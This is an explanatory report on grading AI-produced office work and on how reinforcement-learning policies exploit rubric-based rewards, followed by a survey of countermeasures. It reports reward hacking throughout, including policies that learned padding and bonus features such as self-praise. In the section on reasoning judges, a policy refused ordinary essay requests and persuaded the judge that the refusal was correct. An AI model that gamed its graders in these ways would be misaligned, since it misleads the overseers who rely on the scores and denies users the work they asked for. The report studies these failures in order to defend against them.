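Experts can also judge a deck without writing any criteria. For *GDPval*, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other deliverable that the professional produced. On a public set of 220 tasks, other people in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and professionals.

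Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 study, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. Each verdict combines these strengths, so a company can't tell from the win rate alone which strength to train.

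Work that loses a comparison can also vary widely in quality. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that could have done serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's version was better. A reward based on wins would give a dull report the same score as a dangerous one.

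The requests also supply some of the judgement that a real task requires. Reviewers rated 89% of them well specified. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length by removing details such as where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mostly because it had trouble working out the context. The warehouse deck task is closer to these, because nobody tells the model which line of the customer list matters.

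### What 66% agreement means for a training reward

Each expert comparison took more than an hour, which is far too slow for training, so Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

These figures give partial credit for ties. A verdict is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie, and then:

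agreement = 1 − the difference between the two verdicts

If one grader picks a winner and the other declares a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement, so the automatic grader is 16 points above chance and a second expert is 21 points above.

The 71% can look like a ceiling for any grader, but it compares one fallible person with another. Suppose there are no ties, and each expert independently matches the majority view of the profession with probability p. Two experts agree when both match the majority or both depart from it:

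p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives p of about 0.82. A grader that always matched the majority would therefore agree with individual experts about 82% of the time. The automatic grader's 66% corresponds to matching the majority on about three comparisons in four. These figures are rough, because real experts share habits and some comparisons are closer than others. Even so, a grader could pass 71% and still have room to improve.

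For training, the distance above chance matters most. By that measure, one automatic comparison provides about three-quarters as much information as one expert comparison (16 ÷ 21), and a company can afford far more of them, so random errors largely cancel out. If experts are evenly split between dense and sparse slides, their verdicts won't push the policy either way, which is reasonable.

But the grader agreed less with experts on work from strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove that bias. Inspect Evals also reports that the automatic grader gave one model a higher score than OpenAI's official leaderboard did, where the model was listed at 31.9% wins.

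The other problem is that training requires harder comparisons than the test did. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Experts preferred GPT-4o's version only 12.5% of the time, so a grader that always chose the professional's would look accurate on that model. In training, the attempts come from one policy and resemble one another more closely. Comparing each attempt with the professional's version would work only while the policy wins some comparisons and loses others.

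### The rubrics OpenAI released

OpenAI has since published rubrics and the professionals' own deliverables for the 220 public tasks, according to EvalScope's *GDPval*, the documentation for an open-source testing tool. OpenAI no longer grades other people's submissions. EvalScope still treats comparison by human experts as the standard and a model judge's score as only a rough estimate.

One of the tasks asks an auditor to select a sample from a spreadsheet of financial-crime statistics. Its rubric, which the data files label as human-written, includes these criteria:

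| Criterion (shortened) | Points |
|---|---|
| The file is an Excel workbook named "Sample" | 2 |
| One worksheet has the name "Sample Size Calculation" | 2 |
| The first worksheet has the name "Sample" | 1 |
| Overall formatting and style | 5 |

A program could check the first three criteria, although a misnamed worksheet would hardly bother a reader. The last criterion is worth five points, as much as the other three together, but it doesn't specify what good formatting is. If this rubric were used as a training reward, those five points would depend on the judge's taste.

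The release lets companies train models on the rubrics or on the professionals' answers, which will make later scores on those 220 tasks harder to trust.

### Five rules for a good-looking slide

Two studies from 2026 trained models to make slides, using very different rewards. The first, *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation*, from Peking University and Alibaba, has two Qwen models write each slide as an HTML web page, because this produced much better-looking decks than code that builds PowerPoint files. On one model's decks, a judge's score for visual design was 60% with HTML and 29% with PowerPoint code. The score doesn't measure ease of editing, and office workers will find a web page harder to edit than a PowerPoint slide.

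The researchers first trained the models to imitate slide decks made by stronger models. The models' slides still had overlapping elements, empty areas and lopsided layouts, which the researchers attribute to training on text alone. They then trained the models using GRPO, with a reward that averages five scores, each calculated by a program from the displayed slide.

| Score | What earns full marks | What it can miss |
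|---|---|---|
| Shape | The slide has a 16:9 ratio | Content cropped to fit |
| Use of space | Content fills at least 70% of the central area | A sparse slide that makes one point well |
| Collisions | Nothing overlaps or comes within 8 pixels of the edge | A label next to the wrong bar |
| Balance | Content is spread evenly across the slide | Whether the main figure stands out |
| Type size | Text is between 14 and 52 pixels high | Whether anybody needs the words |

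A program can apply these rules quickly and consistently. Each training step produced 64 decks. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to review a *GDPval* deliverable for the first time, and at that rate a person would need 116 hours to grade the decks from one step.

People still decided what counts as a good slide when they set the thresholds. The score for use of space is 0 if content fills 20% of the central area or less, 0.5 at 45%, and 1 from 70% upwards. A slide that contains only the sentence "The warehouse would lose £20,000 a year" would score close to 0 on this measure, even if it were the most effective slide in the deck. People also chose the weights. One overlap lowers the collision score by 0.5, the slide's reward by 0.1 and the average for a ten-slide deck by 0.01, whether it covers a decorative icon or the slide's key number.

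Reinforcement learning raised the larger model's total on the benchmark PresentBench from 4.16 to 4.36 out of 5. On slide tasks from *GDPval*, which differed more from the training tasks, its total rose from 3.44 to 3.75. With the same settings, the smaller model gained less, from 4.14 to 4.20 on PresentBench and from 3.35 to 3.37 on *GDPval*. Its score for slide shape on the *GDPval* tasks was 0.93 before any training, 0.70 before reinforcement learning and 0.58 after it. Adding a penalty for drift raised its *GDPval* total to 3.62.

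These totals use the same five scores as the reward, so they show that the policy learned the rules but not that people would prefer its slides. The two stronger models that supplied the examples give some reason to doubt that people would.

| Model | PresentBench rubric score | Judge's score for visual design | Total of the five rule-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 82.8% | 76.1% | 4.08 |
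| GLM-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.4% | 4.13 |

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated Qwen's decks as much better designed, while GLM's decks did slightly better under the rules, mainly because they had fewer collisions. We can't tell which result is right without human ratings. The judge may miss small overlaps, or the rules may penalise ambitious layouts that readers would like.

The researchers did have rubrics for content, all written by models. These contained 209,966 criteria for 4,802 tasks, or about 44 per task. To keep the instructions from giving away the answers, the process split the information from each source document into a description of what the deck should cover and facts that would appear only in the rubric. Every key figure and likely factual error needed a matching criterion.

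These rubrics affected the reinforcement learning only through the choice of tasks. Training on tasks where a strong model had scored badly on the rubric worked better than training on tasks where the policy had made ugly slides. The reward still measured only how the slides looked, so it would score Deck A higher than Deck B.

### Recovering the brief from the slides

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) tried to reward what a slide deck communicates as well as how it looks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to research a business topic, plan a deck and build it. The reward is a weighted average of six scores.

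| Score | Weight | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as titles and word counts | 1 | Program |
| Whether all the slides exist and display | 2 | Program |
| Design, judged from the code | 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Design, judged from a picture | 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Content, such as use of topic words and research | 2 | Mostly word matching |
| Recovery of the brief | 2 | A model guesses, then a program compares |

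For the last score, a model sees the finished deck without the brief. It guesses the topic, the audience, the number of slides and the main themes, and a program compares its guesses with the brief:

recovery = 0.40 × topic + 0.25 × audience + 0.15 × number of slides + 0.20 × themes

The idea is attractive because it doesn't need an answer key or a rubric for each task. If a reader can't tell what a deck is about or whom it is for, the deck has a problem that checks on individual slides might not detect.

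But the score covers only what was in the brief. A reader could recover "northern warehouse, for the board, ten slides" from Deck A, Deck B, or a deck that recommended opening the warehouse. The comparison is also crude because it depends largely on shared words. The guess "distribution in the north" is nearly right, but it shares no important word with "northern warehouse decision". The program also compares the guessed themes with the words of the topic. This may be why decks by Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, scored only 0.616 for recovery.

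Training raised the Qwen model's overall score on 48 briefs from 0.544 to 0.724, compared with 0.794 for Claude Opus 4.6. The whole gain appears to come from the model finishing far more decks.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Decks finished | 34 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Overall score, all briefs | 0.544 | 0.724 |
| Overall score per finished deck | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Recovery score, all briefs | 0.412 | 0.530 |
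| Recovery score per finished deck | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The figures per finished deck are estimates that assume unfinished decks scored zero. The scores for displaying the slides, 0.708 and 0.958, support this assumption because they equal the shares of decks finished. The untrained model may have finished only the easier briefs, so the trained model could have improved somewhat on comparable tasks. Still, the results mainly show that a small model learned to complete a long task, and they are weak evidence that recovering the brief, or any other part of the reward, made the decks themselves better.

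The training setup may have contributed. The policy made only two attempts at each prompt, and whenever their scores differed, one got an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so a tiny difference caused by an inconsistent judge counted as much as a large difference in quality. In a longer run, the policy eventually stopped making slides.

People chose the six weights in this reward, set target word counts and told the judge to look for an "executive-ready" appearance. These standards were general, and nobody specified what a particular deck had to contain. In both studies, someone who knew the wholesaler's business would have had no way to train the policy to give the customer more weight than fuel prices.

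### Office benchmarks in late 2026

Newer benchmarks combine several graders. *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 91 tasks from four simulated projects that each last several weeks. The model must find requirements scattered through thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. A rubric of pass-or-fail criteria covers instructions, evidence and conclusions. The quality of the analysis and presentation is judged separately, by comparison with another model's work. This split resembles the one for the warehouse deck, except that comparisons replace written criteria where quality is hard to specify.

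Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule to legal work in a benchmark that uses three judges and 120 private tasks supplied by Harvey, a legal software company. A deliverable that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious invented fact. The judges check the work against its source documents instead of a list of expected mistakes, so they can catch errors that no rubric writer could list in advance. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes another benchmark, APEX-Agents, which tests long professional services tasks that involve several applications.

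Models have improved a great deal on *GDPval* since 2025. LLM Reference's *GDPval* lists a score of 84.9% that OpenAI reported for a model in April 2026, though it doesn't specify how the score treats ties. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which a panel of judges compares models' deliverables in pairs. The results are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The top three models in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* are Claude Opus 5.5 (1866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied.

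These ratings don't show how far the models are ahead of people. An earlier version, from June 2026, set the professionals' work at about 1000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version instead sets one DeepSeek model at 1600, so the two scales aren't comparable. Because the judges are models, a high rating could also partly reflect a style that models rate highly.

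Models still often fail to meet every requirement of a task. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, consists of questions about long professional documents, with detailed grading criteria for each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met all the criteria in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for this kind of work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* quotes the company as describing "targeted training for professional environments" and "polished documents, spreadsheets, and presentations". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said other models played a significant part in supervising the training. OpenAI doesn't explain in either statement what graded the documents or whether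 experts wrote the criteria.

In outside tests, Astra gained on GDP.pdf but scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the version of *GDPval* that Artificial Analysis was using in September. On the usual Elo scale, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. It took an average of 24 turns per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45 and two Claude models took 60. OpenAI says it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. That makes the model cheaper to use but may also give it fewer chances to look at a page and correct it.

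## How models exploit rubrics, and what reduces it

A rubric can be good enough to evaluate a model and still be too weak to train one. An evaluation scores responses the model has written, so a loophole matters only as often as those responses use it. Training keeps searching for responses that score well under the rubric, including kinds that its writers did not anticipate.

Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that earns undeserved full marks. In an evaluation, the trick raises the average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if each training step doubles the trick's odds, about half of all responses will contain it after 10 steps, and 97% after 15. In real training, the trick also becomes more common, though usually more slowly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that a systematic grading error that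 would only add noise to an evaluation becomes an incentive in training.

The table shows three ways this can happen to a rubric for the warehouse memo.

| Source of failure | What the rubric asks for | What the policy learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria leave something out | Correct figures, with nothing about invented facts | A memo with correct figures and a made-up customer complaint |
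| The judge misreads a criterion | An explanation of how frozen goods reduce the saving | A memo that mentions frozen goods without explaining them, which the judge accepts |
| The response meets a criterion in letter only | The most serious risk | A memo that lists thirty risks, one of which is the most serious |

A better judge would prevent only the misreading. The memo's thirty risks include the most serious one, so the judge is right to mark the criterion as met. Whoever wrote the criterion assumed that a writer who named the risk would also recognise its importance.

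### Why errors about the best responses matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, studied which grading errors do the most damage. In an idealised version of training with a penalty for drift, the policy's probability of writing each response changes in proportion to:

e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β weakens the penalty and gives the model more freedom to pursue reward. If the original model's responses have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula determines how much of the trained model's writing comes from the original model's best- and worst-scoring responses.

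| β | From the top-scoring tenth | From the lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 63% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 86% | Less than 0.01% |

As the penalty weakens, the policy stops writing bad responses, so it hardly matters whether the rubric ranks them correctly. Errors about the top-scoring responses matter increasingly. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward can approach the best possible result if it ranks the best 10% of responses correctly, even if it misgrades all the others.

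Ordinary synthetic rubrics are worst at ranking responses from strong models. GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics from the prompts alone, and researchers compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's overall preferences between pairs of responses. The scores matched the preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so agreement could fall below 50%, but ties are also a real problem for training because they give the policy nothing to learn from.

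### When the training score and quality separate

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked this problem while training Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade Qwen's answers on separate benchmarks. They used Claude only for these checks because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

In the medical run, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's score peaked at 31.2%. Claude's score then declined while GPT-4o mini's kept rising, to 72%. In the scientific run, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Stricter grading would explain lower scores throughout, but not scores that fell while the other judge's rose. The answers also got visibly worse. Many late ones consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in the scientific run every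 late answer reached the length limit.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of this comes from the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the results with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share, by weight, of the criteria the policy had just begun to earn credit for that all three stronger models rejected.

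| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the three models before training | New credit that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training, most of the new medical credit the policy earned from the judge with 82.9% agreement was undeserved, though that level of agreement might be acceptable in an evaluation. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

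The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited something the answer had only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. The first kind of mistake supports the rule that a criterion should test one thing, because a judge then can't give full credit for an answer that meets only part of it.

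These comparisons don't show which of a judge's many preferences a policy has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the cause visible by adding a known preference to the reward:

training reward = normal score + 0.5 if the response has a chosen feature

The features included particular words and praise of the response's own quality. In six of eight runs, the policy learned to use the feature while its normal score stalled or fell. Normal training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

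The policies began exploiting the bonus anywhere from step 68 to step 478. They tended to start earlier when good answers already contained the feature more often than bad ones. Habits that look useful may therefore be the easiest to exploit, because training first reinforces them along with good answers.

### Better rubric scores for worse answers

Accurate verdicts don't solve the problem if the rubric gives too little weight to faults. Mahmoud and colleagues used the three stronger models to compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% without it.

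On a seven-point scale, model judges without a rubric rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality. This is fairly strong evidence against the trained policy, because models that grade writing often favour long answers, yet these judges preferred the original model's shorter ones. Without a rubric, however, they may have missed important medical content.

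The researchers then had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Those that require the judge to verify that something is true, or the answer to leave something out, made up only 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

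This imbalance is hard to avoid, because it is far easier for an expert to list what a good answer should contain than to list every way it could mislead. HealthBench's physicians put 76.1% of their weight on what an answer should include. The evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the policy with more weight on faults. It also doesn't distinguish missing criteria from criteria that were met literally but not as intended. A needless disclaimer could count as either, because it satisfies a safety criterion and no other criterion penalises it.

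### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then used each judge to train policies on general requests and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

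| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 = perfect) | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Stayed low despite high training rewards |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses poorly predicted how well it would train a policy. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of any judge in the table, yet policies learned to exploit it. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the exploitation. Among the reasoning judges, those that reasoned longer trained better policies, as scored by gpt-oss-120b.

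The reasoning judges' success was misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B policy and found that every one refused an ordinary request, such as one for a short essay, and added text that convinced the judge that refusal was correct. The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, an unrelated model using a different method and different prompts. As the judge for the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

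The smaller judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. gpt-oss-120b gave poor ratings to policies trained with reasoning judges that hadn't learned from its reasoning. A possible explanation is that the smaller judges picked up the larger model's blind spots from its reasoning, so the same outputs fooled both.

### Changing the criteria during training

Over hundreds of training steps, a policy can learn to exploit weaknesses in a fixed rubric. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) update the rubric at every step while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. A second model reads several of the policy's attempts and the documents retrieved for them, then writes new criteria. Some reward useful findings that the old rubric missed, and others penalise new tricks, such as copying passages word for word to make citations look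 accurate. The system drops any criterion that gives every attempt the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most across attempts.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Updating the criteria contributed only a small part of this gain. In a separate comparison, removing the updates lowered the average by up to two points, although the gap widened as training went on. The final run used 27,000 GPU hours, or about 70 days on 16 GPUs. No person had to write criteria during training, but people had written or checked the rubrics in all four benchmarks. The benchmarks were a necessary check because Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always mean a better benchmark result.

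In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) started with human-written rubrics containing about 49,000 criteria for 3,364 prompts. During training, OpenAI's o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to each prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It wrote about eight new criteria for differences the rubric didn't cover. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on everyday requests.

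| Rubric used in training | Score on separate human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.4 | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Synthetic, fixed | 58.8 | 39.5% | 28.2% |
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general rules | 59.4 | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written, plus criteria added during training | 63.2 | 55.0% | 30.4% |

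Fixed human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points, but the whole gain disappeared after adjusting for length (last column). Adding criteria during training did improve the length-adjusted win rate, though by much less, and a fixed list of general rules did almost as well. The added criteria had a clearer advantage on the human-written rubrics. In this method, people supply the starting rubrics and a model updates them.

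Newer methods also train the model that writes the rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the rubric writer and the policy within each training step, while *EvoLM* (2026) trains both without verifiers or human preference labels. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the criteria became more concrete as training progressed. These methods further reduce the human work, but they make it harder for a person to know what was being rewarded at any given step.

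A change that takes much less work is to keep the rubric as written but score answers on only part of it. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30–50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every answer to a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on the steps that omit that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways still tends to score higher. In the scientific run, this raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. The medical gain was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%.

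The method needs no extra judging or human work, but it only slows the decline. Even with half of the criteria left out, Claude's score in the scientific run fell by 16.4 points from its peak. Repeated criteria also weaken the effect, because if three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Leaving out similar criteria as a group improved the results further.

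### Finding weaknesses before training

A company can also strengthen a rubric before the policy starts learning from it. Zhang and colleagues did this by adding criteria that separate excellent responses from good ones. GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring responses to a prompt, identified what distinguished them and revised the rubric, then repeated the process. In a medical example, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

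Revising the rubrics helped more when the responses used to revise them came from stronger models. On health prompts, policies trained with the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger version of the same model. Revising the rubrics with one pair of responses from a modest model raised the win rate to 22.4%, while a pair from a stronger model raised it to 26.5%. Four pairs from a varied set of strong models raised it to 34.4%, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

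The revised rubrics also allowed longer training before it began to do harm. They still agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half of the pairs from the stronger model, so much of their weakness in comparing the best responses remained. GPT-4.1 both revised the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the HealthBench gain is better evidence than the agreement rate. The method needs no experts if stronger models can supply the example responses.

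In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a second model confirms the flaw, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds. For a question about the capital of France, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia. In another case, a criterion asked for a definition of convergence without stating the correct one, so an incorrect definition passed.

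Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt ranked the better of two responses higher 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for rubrics repaired by this process. In later training, the repaired rubrics produced the best results in 13 of 15 settings. The process needs several extra model calls for each rubric but no human work. However, it can only repair flaws that the checking model recognises, and in the tests on unanswerable questions, models disagreed widely about what counted as an exploit.

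### Using programs for individual criteria

Yu and colleagues at Huawei leave as few criteria as possible to the judge. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as a date or number, a language model finds the value in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. Criteria that depend on meaning still go to a judge.

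For the warehouse memo, a model could extract the annual saving and a program could check that it is £100,000. A judge would still decide whether the explanation makes sense. The method also gives no reward to a response that fails an essential criterion, so extra details can't make up for a dangerous error the way they did in the bicarbonate dose example.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on questions about images and tested it on 15 benchmarks. Across three sets of training questions, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training that checked only the final answer. In separate tests, the program checks and the hidden answers reduced the number of bad responses that received credit. The benchmark gains reflect the whole method, so they don't show how much the program checks contributed.

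People have to write each kind of check, decide where it applies, and add new checks for new kinds of task. A program can then run them indefinitely at almost no cost. These checks reduce misreadings, but they can't find a fault that no criterion mentions.

### Independent judges and human readers

A judge not used in training can show when to stop training. In the medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, stopping when Claude's scores peaked would have avoided 360 steps that made the policy worse. This works best with judges from different companies, which are less likely to share the same weaknesses. It needs little human work, but the Arena-Hard result shows that a policy can fool even a judge it never trained against.

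Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rose as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger models' score. With the weaker judge, the training score never indicated when to stop. But the measure tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

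Human readers can notice such a problem even if no criterion covers it. In the Meta and Yale study, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b gave the refusals high scores, but anyone who had asked for an essay would have seen that it was missing. Reading the highest-scoring answers is a good use of limited time, since training makes answers like them more common.

Regular human review has to continue for as long as training does, because each new version of the policy may have learned a new way to exploit the rubric. Reading a hundred short answers might take an afternoon, but reading a hundred office documents could take weeks. None of these studies compared training with and without regular human review, so its benefit is unmeasured.

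An exploit can be hard to stop even after researchers find it. Liu and colleagues read the refusals and rewrote the judge's instructions several times to rule them out, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect them.
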